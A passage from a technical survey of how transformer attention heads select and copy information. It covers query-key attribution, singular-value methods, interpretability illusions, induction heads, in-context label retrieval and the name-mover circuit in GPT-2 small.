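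| Values of the image | The original answer, inside its own star | 95.4% |

So the queries carry what to look for, the keys carry what is where, and matching them selects a panel. The heads then copy the location of that panel. Swapping the values, as in the last row, didn't change the location because the panels are in the same places in both images.

A second set of heads then copies that location from the shape word to the colon after which the model writes its answer. Patching only the values that 16 of these heads read, with their queries and keys unchanged, moved the answer to the source's panel in 87.5% of pairs. A third set of heads uses the copied location to attend back to the image and retrieve the letter. The location is thus produced by one selection, copied forward, and used to guide another selection a few layers later.

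### Tracing a score back to pairs of features

Patching shows that a head's queries or keys matter, but each of them mixes many directions. Kamath and colleagues separate these with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Let $f_m$ be the vector for feature $m$, and $a_m(i)$ its activation at position $i$. The attention score is then a sum over pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side:

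$$\sqrt{d_{head}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\, a_n(j)\; f_m^T W_{QK} f_n \;+\; \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

The list of these terms is called a query-key attribution. For example, most of a score might come from pairing a feature for "a name should come next" in the query with a feature for "this is a name" in the key. The errors are what the autoencoder failed to capture.

A second quantity, the head loading, measures what the head does with the attention it pays. For a source feature $v_s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $v_t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

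$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^T\, W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\right) A^{h}_{p_t p_s}$$

This measure of copying is large if the head attends from the target's position to the source's and its output-value circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. It holds the attention weights fixed, and the query-key attribution then explains those weights. Kamath and colleagues compute both only between adjacent layers. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned.

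Their method also allows a cleaner intervention than changing the stream. They can scale a feature only where chosen heads read it through the query-key circuit, leaving the values unchanged. If the model's answer changes, the feature affected it through selection, even if the same heads also copy that feature.

The attributions explain scores, but the head's output depends on attention weights, so a large contribution to one position's score matters little if every other position gets the same. Kamath and colleagues list the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but someone still has to search them for the comparisons that mattered. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) rates each earlier component by how much its contributions vary across positions, so a component that adds 5 to every score gets a rating of zero. On the Mary and John sentences,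 this method recovers which connections in GPT-2 small run through queries, which through keys and which through values, without interventions. The results agree with those from earlier path patching.

### Finding the directions a head matches on

An autoencoder's features come from the stream as a whole and may not be the units on which a particular head matches. Another approach starts from the head's own weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces by singular value decomposition, and for the query-key matrix this gives

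$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T, \qquad \sqrt{d_{head}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction that the head reads at the query position, and each $v_k$ is the direction at the key position that it is matched with. The number $\sigma_k$ determines how much a match between them contributes to the attention score.

Franco and Crovella (2025) used this in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* to find what causes a head to attend from one token to another. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the goal as finding the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. Softmax makes this problem hard to solve, so they replaced softmax with a linear measure: the score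 of the chosen token minus the average score of all the others.

In a follow-up, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) stop using the linear stand-in. Their method, ACC++, treats every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the real attention weight, then removes them one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. It reports the signals it removed.

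With the true softmax, the average circuit found in Google's Gemma-2 2B on the task with two names shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections. Most signals used a single singular direction. Franco and colleagues then had a language model write a short description of each signal. The descriptions picked out the right contexts better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, but for only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A head can evidently match on something very narrow that we have no word for.

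Franco and colleagues include a signal if the head would have attended less to that token without it. The model's answer may still not depend on that signal, as the example with equal values showed. They therefore also removed signals from the stream, which often changed performance on the task even though it barely altered the stream vectors.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* works the other way around, starting from a concept and looking for where a head encodes it. For each query, the experimenter collects keys that match it on that concept and keys that don't, keeping other things as equal as possible. Averaging the products $q k^T$ over each group gives two matrices, and their difference isolates the part of the match due to the concept. A singular value decomposition of this difference gives the number of dimensions the concept takes up and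 the subspaces it occupies in query space and key space.

The method's first test was a toy task that gives an unusually pure case of selection. A single head sees 16 vectors, each containing an address (two hidden variables) and a payload (one of ten labels). A separate selector vector contains a pointer, which encodes the same two variables differently, and no information about the label. The head has to output the label at the matching address. Trained heads were right 99% of the time in most settings. Swapping the address coordinates between two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved far less.

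In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, some heads pick items of a requested kind from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, took up one dimension in these heads. Swapping those five dimensions between a fruit and an animal moved only part of the attention from one to the other, so these heads must also match on something else. In prompts that placed nine items in nine boxes, an item's order took up two or three dimensions and its identity nine or ten. Swapping both moved most of the attention.

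This method finds only what the experimenter thinks to look for. It also has trouble with superposition. When the two variables in the toy task together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head encoded them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered how many dimensions each variable used.

### Compensation and dormant directions

An intervention can fail to change a model's answer even though the model normally uses the direction. When one head stops attending to a position, a later head may start attending there instead. Kamath and colleagues suspect this is why they had to intervene on many heads at once, roughly 3% to 10% of them in one case. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, so that none could compensate, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. There may be no fact about which single head performs a computation. *When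 Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies small transformers whose correct computation is known in advance, and finds that the task constrains only the heads' total contribution.

The opposite mistake is to find an effect along a direction that the model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network to show how this can happen. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The output therefore comes entirely from the third number. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always zero.

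If the input is 1 and we patch in activations from an input of 3, patching the first or second hidden number alone doesn't change the output. Patching along the diagonal between them changes the hidden numbers from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output to 3, which looks exactly like a successful patch. The patch has used variation in the first number, which is disconnected, to push the second, which is dormant, to a value it never normally takes.

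They found the same thing in GPT-2 small. On the name sentences, they searched an MLP layer for the direction whose patching did most to reverse the model's preference between the two names. The best one reduced the preference by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer slightly increased it. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction found by the same kind of search in the residual stream passed this test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Anything over 100% reverses the preference on average.)

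A head could produce the same illusion. Suppose one direction varies with some property but the head's keys can't read it, and another is readable but doesn't normally vary with the property. Patching along their sum would move the head's attention, and we might wrongly conclude that the head selects on the property. The risk is greatest when the experimenter has searched for the direction with the largest effect. To test for the illusion, we can use the same check as Makelov and colleagues, removing the part of the direction that the head can't read and seeing whether the patch still works.

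Researchers disagree about how often this is really an illusion, and *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds to the argument. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their tiny network. If we rotate the coordinates of its hidden layer, the diagonal direction becomes the one the network uses to compute its output, and the others become the disconnected and dormant pair. Makelov and colleagues think real models are different, because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

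## Induction heads: matching on one direction, copying another

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in a text. If token B immediately followed token A earlier, and A has now appeared again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, A is "cat" and B is "sat". The head uses different information to find the right position and to copy what is there.

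Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. One-layer models never have them, because the mechanism needs two heads in different layers.

### The mechanism step by step

The earlier of the two is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it. At "sat" it attends to "cat" and writes a transformed copy of that token's direction into the stream. In the notation of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), it turns a feature X into prev(X), which means "the previous token was X". The stream at "sat" then contains both the direction for "sat" and prev(cat).

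The induction head itself acts in a later layer, at the second "cat":

1. Its query reads the direction for "cat".
2. Its keys read the prev directions at every position so far. Only "sat" has prev(cat), so the key at "sat" matches the query best.
3. Softmax turns this high score into most of the attention weight.
4. Its values read the direction for "sat", and its output-value circuit turns this into a direction that raises the logit of "sat".

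Steps 1 and 2 are an example of key composition. If $e_{cat}$ is the direction for "cat", the previous-token head contributes this term to the score, before the usual division:

$$e_{cat}^T\, W_{QK}^{ind}\, W_{OV}^{prev}\, e_{cat}$$

For the head to work with any token, the product of the two matrices has to give a larger number when the tokens on both sides match than when they differ.

The model therefore reads A's identity in both ways. The previous-token head reads it to copy it forward. The induction head then reads it to decide where to attend, using its keys to read the copy and its query to read the second occurrence of A. The induction head reads B's identity only to copy it.

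If we replace "sat" with "slept", the head attends to the same position and promotes "slept". If we replace both occurrences of "cat" with "dog", the head still promotes "sat", and we can't tell from its output which word it matched on. If we replace only one "cat", the match fails. So the head's attention depends on whether the two tokens agree, not on which token they are.

Real heads only approximate this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that A and B are largely decoupled, although some heads may specialise in certain tokens. Elhage and colleagues also mention another way to build an induction head, which models like GPT-2 can use because they store each token's position in the stream.

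### Early tests for matching and copying

Elhage and colleagues used the weights to test the two halves of the mechanism separately. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the matrix that compares tokens in the attention score has mostly positive eigenvalues, tokens tend to match themselves. If the matrix that runs from an attended token to the logits has mostly positive eigenvalues, tokens tend to raise their own logits. The induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures.

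This test could look circular, because Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads partly for their strong key composition. They replied that strong composition did not have to be positive and did not require the output-value circuits to copy. They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one last time, even though knowing which words usually go together could not help.

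The weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head has to pass two tests:

- *Prefix matching*: it attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one.
- *Copying*: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Prefix matching is a test of the query-key circuit, and copying is a test of the output-value circuit.

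Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, typically after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The 500th token of a passage had been less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th, and it became about 0.4 nats easier. (One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this advantage, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

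### Matching on a rhyme

These tests show that a head matches and copies, but not which directions it matches on in ordinary text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied those directions in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Induction heads in its early layers often match literal tokens, while those in its middle layers match more loosely. Some match words across languages, and others match "aunt" with "uncle".

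One head matches rhymes. When a line of verse ends in "gleam", the head attends to the line break after an earlier line that ended in "dream". The largest contribution to the attention score comes from pairing a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. This matching is more abstract than in literal induction, but the output-value circuit works the same way, turning "the current token is a line break" into "output a line break".

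Outside induction, heads also select on directions that earlier heads have copied. Luger and colleagues found a head that tends to attend between things that don't belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had copied Zambia features from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a", and the later head's keys read them. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

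### Removing the match in "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues intervened on the matching in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier attribution graph, with attention frozen, had shown the copying but not why the model attended to "Sally".

Query-key attribution showed that the copying heads roughly follow two rules. They attend to any name, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. The second rule relies on a "Name of Aunt/Uncle" feature on the key side, at "Sally".

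Kamath and colleagues then scaled this feature only within the query-key circuits of selected heads. The name was still there to copy, so the change affected the answer only through where those heads attended. When they removed the feature from the keys, induction stopped completely and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. It apparently still had the information that an aunt's name should come next, but it no longer retrieved the right one.

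An earlier step had copied the information about "Aunt" to "Sally". Nearly all the strong connections between the two words ran through one set of heads, and most of these connections turned an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature. In Haiku, the heads' attention scores came mainly from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title preceding name" feature in the key, which is active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." In the simple picture, such heads attend to the previous token because of its position. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position out of this analysis, but they expect it to matter when a text mentions several people with titles.

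A variant of the prompt introduces "Aunt Mary Sue" and stops after the second "Aunt Mary". Haiku continues with "Sue", and two separate matches contribute to the attention score:

| Feature in the query | Feature in the key at "Sue" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | "Token after 'Mary'" | Strong |
| "Name of Aunt/Uncle" | "Name of Aunt/Uncle" | Strong |
| "Mary" | "Name of Aunt/Uncle" | Weak |
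| "Name of Aunt/Uncle" | "Token after 'Mary'" | Weak |

The first row is ordinary induction. The match must use at least two dimensions, because the mixed pairs would also have contributed if the heads had reduced each side to a single number before comparing them. Matching alone doesn't fully explain where the heads attend, since they also attend more to names in general, whatever is in the query. Removing a direction that a head selects on won't always change where it attends, because other factors may make it attend to the same place.

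### A class in the keys and a label in the values

Kamath and colleagues changed only what the keys read. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, ran a fuller test on a more abstract form of induction. They changed what the heads match on and what they copy, one at a time, and checked that each change acts through a different circuit of the same heads.

Gao and Gao's prompts are lists of short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label. For example, "bar" might follow every complaint and "foo" every compliment. The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to give the right label. They mostly studied Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers, and repeated many of the experiments in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured the margin, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 2 nats, the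 model assigns the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

The stream at each label token contains the label's identity, which comes from the token itself. It also contains the class of the preceding sentence, such as "complaint", which about twenty heads in the middle layers copy there. About ninety later heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend from the final arrow to the labels whose class matches that of the new sentence and copy those labels forward. In the pattern "A B … A", the class is A and the label is B.

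Gao and Gao first swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, which reverses the right answer and moved Qwen's margin by −7.18 nats. They then ran the original prompt with some activations patched in from the swapped one. Patching the keys and values of the label tokens at every layer reproduced the whole effect, but this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts are identical everywhere else. A narrower patch, of only the label tokens' values in layers 21–29, was more informative and reproduced 86% of the effect.

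Next they left the labels alone and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that "foo" might now follow a complaint. This moved the margin by −2.87 nats, of which patching the label tokens in layers 21–29 carried −2.35. Gao and Gao attribute this to the keys in their main text, but their table of effects lists the same patch as covering both keys and values. The results for the eight readers with the sharpest attention separate the two more clearly:

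| Change to the prompt | Full effect (nats) | Patching the eight readers' keys | Patching the eight readers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the labels | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Change one sentence's class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

In a control, replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length moved the margin by only +0.08 nats, so the effect comes from the class and not from other details of the sentence.

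These results show that reading to select and reading to copy can be causally separated in the same heads and at the same positions. One change to a label token's residual stream alters where the heads attend, and another alters what they copy. The separation isn't perfect, since exchanging the labels also changed the keys enough to move the margin by 0.56 nats in the opposite direction. The figures also pool eight heads. Because Qwen's heads share keys and values in groups of four, the patches may have affected other heads in the same groups.

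Both readings pass the test of causal dependence, which leaves open whether either is consumption.

No single reader contributes much to the margin. Removing twenty of them lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing the most important one lowered it by only 0.09. No head in Qwen writes more than about 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so the model has to add up many small contributions. Another two dozen heads suppress whichever label came last. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats but left the model biased towards the most recent label.

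### The query uses a different direction from the key

In Qwen, a single direction at the label tokens distinguishes the two classes. Two heads, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, write the class of the new sentence at the final arrow along a different direction, which Gao and Gao call the query code. The query code has a cosine of only 0.07 with the direction in the keys, so the readers match two nearly perpendicular directions.

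They can still match because $W_{QK}$ transforms the direction in the keys before comparing it with the query code. For each reader, Gao and Gao worked out which direction at the arrow would favour keys of one class over the other. The space spanned by these directions contained 64% of what the two heads wrote, compared with 4% for a random space of the same size.

The query code is unusual in that later heads use it almost entirely to decide where to attend. Replacing the new sentence with one of the other class moved the margin by −1.33 nats, and patching only the outputs of the two heads moved it by −0.53. When Gao and Gao repeated this patch with the queries of layers 24–35 held at their original values, the margin moved by only −0.04. About 93% of the code's effect therefore passes through the queries of later heads. In SmolLM3 and Llama, more heads share the same job.

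Another experiment confirmed that a match needs the class direction at both the labels and the new sentence's arrow. Qwen can't learn some classes from examples, such as those based on the third letter of a word. For these classes, Gao and Gao wrote a class direction into the stream by hand at the labels of the right class and at the arrow, and accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it at only one of the two places had almost no effect.

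### A gate on the whole process

Attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing to retrieve still has to attend somewhere. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads without a match attend to the first token and add almost nothing to the residual stream. Gao and Gao's reader heads also fall back on the first position, and a direction at the final arrow controls how much. Gao and Gao call this direction the gate.

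The gate depends on whether any label has appeared more than once. Its strength is about +18 when labels repeat and −21 in matched prompts where every label is different. Sixteen heads in layers 1–9 detect repeats by attending from each label to earlier copies of it. Heads in layers 20–23 then copy this information to the final arrow. Patching their values carried 93–100% of the difference in the gate's strength, while patching their keys carried 3–10%. Removing the sixteen detectors reduced the gate's strength from +18.3 to −0.3, about halfway to its value without repeats. Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from.

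Adding the gate direction to prompts without repeats lowered the first position's score relative to the scores of the matching labels. The drop was between 1.75 and 3.65 in the three strongest readers. The gap between matching and non-matching labels grew by less than 0.5. The gate mainly determines whether a reader retrieves anything and has little influence on which label.

Suppose the first position has a score of 3, two matching labels have scores of 1 each, and two non-matching labels have scores of 0 each. The first position gets 73% of the attention, the two matching labels together get 20%, and the two non-matching labels together get 7%. If the gate lowers the first position's score by 3.25, its share falls to 9%, while the matching labels' share rises to 66% and the non-matching labels' share to 24%. Each matching label still gets about 2.7 times as much attention as each non-matching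 one.

Selection by the readers accounts for only part of the gate's effect. When Gao and Gao removed the gate direction only from the queries of twenty readers, its effect on the margin fell by a quarter to a third. The rest goes through heads and MLPs they have not identified. The gate is also weaker in Llama, which gives a label in 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

The experiments cover a narrow task, with short sentences and at most twelve examples in most prompts, but the mechanism is fairly general within that task. Gao and Gao found readers and a working gate in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the heads they had identified in the 4-billion-parameter base model still retrieved labels in the version trained to follow instructions.

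To find out why a gate forms, they trained small four-layer transformers on an artificial version of the task. In six runs, retrieving a label was always correct, and the models learned the task without developing a gate. In five more runs, the correct answer was unpredictable unless a label had repeated. Four of these models learned the task, and all four developed a gate. The gate probably formed because it reduced errors by holding back retrieval when the examples didn't help predict the answer. By Goldstein and Levinstein's standard, the gate therefore has a function, even though it adds no content to the label the readers copy.

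## Name-mover heads: which name to attend to and which name to copy

An induction head attends to a position because information there matches the current token. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model must instead avoid the repeated name, John, and answer "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does this. To their knowledge, it was the largest attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. Researchers were still testing and revising the result in 2026.

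The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. As a whole, it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. The table lists the heads that matter most here. L9H6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Heads | Where they act | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads (L0H1, L3H0) | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the first "John" was |
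| Induction heads (L5H5, L6H9) | Second "John" | "went", just after the first "John" | Where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10) | Final "to" | Second "John" | Which name and which position to avoid |
| Name movers (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0) | Final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |

### Copying the name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits. Three of these heads, the name movers, clearly favoured the right name. At the final "to", their attention weight on "Mary" averages 0.59.

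To check whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's output-value matrix, and converted the result into logits. This simulates the head attending only to that name. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

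This test doesn't depend on which name is right. A name mover will copy "John" as readily as "Mary" if it attends to "John", so whether it copies the right name depends entirely on where it attends.

### Choosing through the query

The keys at "Mary" and the first "John" can't do much to make that choice, because the model computes them from the text up to those points, and that text doesn't show which name will be repeated. The final "to" comes after the repetition, so its query can depend on which name was repeated.

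Wang and colleagues therefore looked for earlier heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four, which they called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). When they patched the route from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They copy a direction from there into the residual stream at "to", and the name movers' queries read that copy to decide which name to attend to.

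### A token signal and a position signal

The information that the S-inhibition heads copy could identify the repeated name in two ways. A *token signal* would carry the name itself, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs. A *position signal* would carry the position of the name's first occurrence, so that the name movers avoid that position regardless of which name is there. In ordinary sentences, both signals always pick out the same name.

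To separate them, Wang and colleagues wrote altered versions of each sentence:

- "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" keeps the position signal, because the second of the two names is still the repeated one. The token signal now concerns an unrelated name.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal.
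- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both.

(The names here are only illustrations.) Combining these changes gives six versions, including the original. They ran the model on each version, recorded the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads and patched them into the run on the original sentence. The table shows the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" after each patch:

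| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the token signal alone costs about 1.8, and the model still prefers "Mary". Inverting the position signal alone costs about 4.5 and makes it prefer "John". A simple sum fits all six results, with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

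$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{pos} + 0.99\, S_{tok}$$

Here $S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{tok}$ is 1 for the original token signal, −1 for the inverted one, and 0 for an unrelated name.

When both signals are inverted, the model predicts "John" nearly as strongly as it had predicted "Mary". The name movers now attend to the first "John" and copy it, although the names in the sentence and the heads' ability to copy them haven't changed.

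In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on new sentences and got similar weights, 2.005 for position and 0.768 for the token. They also tried to locate each signal, which Wang and colleagues had not done. The best assignment of whole heads put the position signal in L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6 and the token signal in L8H10. Learning a subspace within the heads' outputs worked better, reducing the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the token.

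Those errors are still large. The square root of 2.2 is about 1.5, so a typical error is about 1.5 logits, while the fitted formula gives an undisturbed sentence a logit difference of only 2.8. The two signals describe average behaviour well but individual sentences only roughly.

### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but copy the position of the first, so something must already have written that position at the second "John".

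By patching routes into the S-inhibition heads' values, Wang and colleagues found four heads that do this. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" back to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John", using the mechanism described in the previous section. An induction head would ordinarily promote "went" as the next word. Here its output also marks a position, a use that Wang and colleagues had not expected and did not explain in detail.

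They tested this explanation by patching the outputs of these four heads. Outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. So this route carries information about position and almost none about the name. The token signal probably has a shorter route, since the S-inhibition heads attend to a position where the token is "John".

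The position of the first "John" therefore passes through both kinds of reading:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads match the second "John" with the first and write where the first one was.
2. S-inhibition heads read this through their values and copy it to the final "to".
3. Name movers read the copy through their queries and attend elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues call this communicating by pointers, because the heads share the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself. Viewed on its own, the head at step 2 appears to pass information along. That information first affects the choice of name at step 3, and it never appears in the answer.

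In the second step, the duplicate-token heads affect the S-inhibition heads' keys as well as their values, apparently with opposite effects on the answer. A patch that changed everything the S-inhibition heads read from the duplicate-token heads would mix the two effects.

It is also unclear exactly what the position signal encodes, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it is mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the name. When they patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "Johns", the logit difference barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). The signal therefore doesn't seem to encode a word's absolute position in the text.

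### Switching the avoided name by hand

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found a much more compact description. They used singular value decomposition to split each S-inhibition head's output-value matrix into 64 components. Each component can write along only one direction, scaled by a single number. They then calculated from the weights how strongly the query-key circuit of L9H9, a name mover, would respond to each component.

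In each S-inhibition head, one or two components stood out. In L8H6, for example, one was five standard deviations above the average. Merullo and colleagues measured the name mover's preference for the right name as the attention weight on "Mary" minus the weight on the first "John". Deleting the leading component of a single head usually reduced this preference by 7–14%, though deleting L7H3's alone had little effect.

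Next they replaced the entire output of L8H10 with one component's vector, multiplied by a number of their choice. This discards any information L8H10 had taken from the sentence. They tried it on 100 sentences in which the right name came first and 100 in which it came second. A negative number made the name mover avoid the first name and a positive number made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. Vectors from unrelated heads had no such effect.

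This is an unusually clear example of reading to select. The vector contains no name, so its effect depends on the name at the position where the name mover attends. The same vector leads to "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another.

Merullo and colleagues also checked whether the effect could be the illusion that Makelov and colleagues warned about, in which a patch works by activating a normally dormant direction. Patching these one-dimensional subspaces between matched sentences removed 97.5% of the average logit difference and changed the model's answer in 35% of cases. A single optimised direction did only somewhat better, removing 111.5% of the difference and changing the answer in 45.1% of cases. Because Merullo and colleagues found their components from the weights, without searching for the largest effect, these results are good evidence that the model normally uses them.

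When Merullo and colleagues kept only the leading component of each S-inhibition head, the average preference for the right name fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so the leading components don't carry the whole signal. Mueller and colleagues assigned L8H10 to the token signal, but its leading component here behaves like a position signal. Their assignment seems loose, since putting L8H10 in the position group in place of L7H9 would have raised the error only from 2.45 to 2.52. A single head probably carries some of both signals, along different directions.

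The duplicate-token head L3H0 similarly communicates with the S-inhibition heads through their values, using two components. Adding or removing those components in the stream at one of the names also changed which name the name mover avoided.

Merullo and colleagues looked for a similar channel in key composition, from a previous-token head, L4H11, to the keys of the induction head L5H5, but no component stood out. The reason may be the amount of information the channel has to carry, rather than anything specific to keys. One number is enough to encode "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second", but an induction head has to match any of about 50,000 tokens.

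The position channel also helps with lists of objects. In one task, a prompt lists several objects to buy and then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. One component could direct the name mover only to the first or the last object. With three components from different S-inhibition heads, Merullo and colleagues could direct it to any object in a short list. Setting these components according to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four. At around nine or ten objects, the regions for different list positions in the three-dimensional space defined by these components became small and fragmented, so the channel seems able to distinguish only a limited number of positions.

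### Heads that write the opposite

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that favour the wrong name, L10H7 and L11H10. These negative name movers attend to names like ordinary name movers, but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. They scored 98% in a version of the copying test with the sign of the output-value matrix reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction produces a high loss in training.

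McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it does much the same thing throughout. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" because it has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

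They tested its two halves on the weights. For the query, they used the direction that raises a given token's logit, as if the model were about to predict that token. For the keys, they used the stream that each token in the vocabulary produces after the first MLP. The query matched its own token best for 95.72% of the vocabulary. The match was much less consistent when the query came from a token in the text instead of one the model was about to predict. This suggests that the head was not simply matching similar vectors, which was possible because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them.

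The output-value circuit was analyzed by calculating what the head writes when it attends to a single token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

They then removed everything from L10H7 that didn't fit this description. They let it attend only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered the attended token's logit. The restricted head preserved 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions, compared with 95.2% when they restricted only the attention and 81.1% when they restricted only the output. The attention restriction was fairly loose, so its higher figure doesn't show that we understand the query better than the output.

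In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers copy the name at the final "to" by writing into the residual stream a direction that raises the logit of "Mary". L10H7, in a later layer, reads that direction in its query and uses it to attend to "Mary".

Like a name mover, L10H7 reads the name in its values, but it writes the opposite, so its effect on the answer is reversed. This still counts as copying in the broad sense used so far, because the output is a linear transform of what the head read and so preserves which name it was. L10H7 changes the prediction directly and consistently, whereas if a head only passed the name along, its effect would depend on later components. The change L10H7 makes is also useful, since removing its direct effect took the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

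### Removing the name movers

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads compensated, including eight that they named backup name movers. Some of these attend and copy much as the name movers do, while others attend equally to both names or attend more to the wrong one.

McDougall and colleagues explain much of this by changes in where other heads attend. When a name mover writes "Mary", the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 attend to "Mary" more, and the backup heads attend to it less. Without the name movers, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more, and both changes favor the correct answer. The two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation. The backup heads respond mainly to something other than the direction that raises the name's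 logit, since removing that direction from the change in their queries made little difference. Nobody had identified what they respond to instead.

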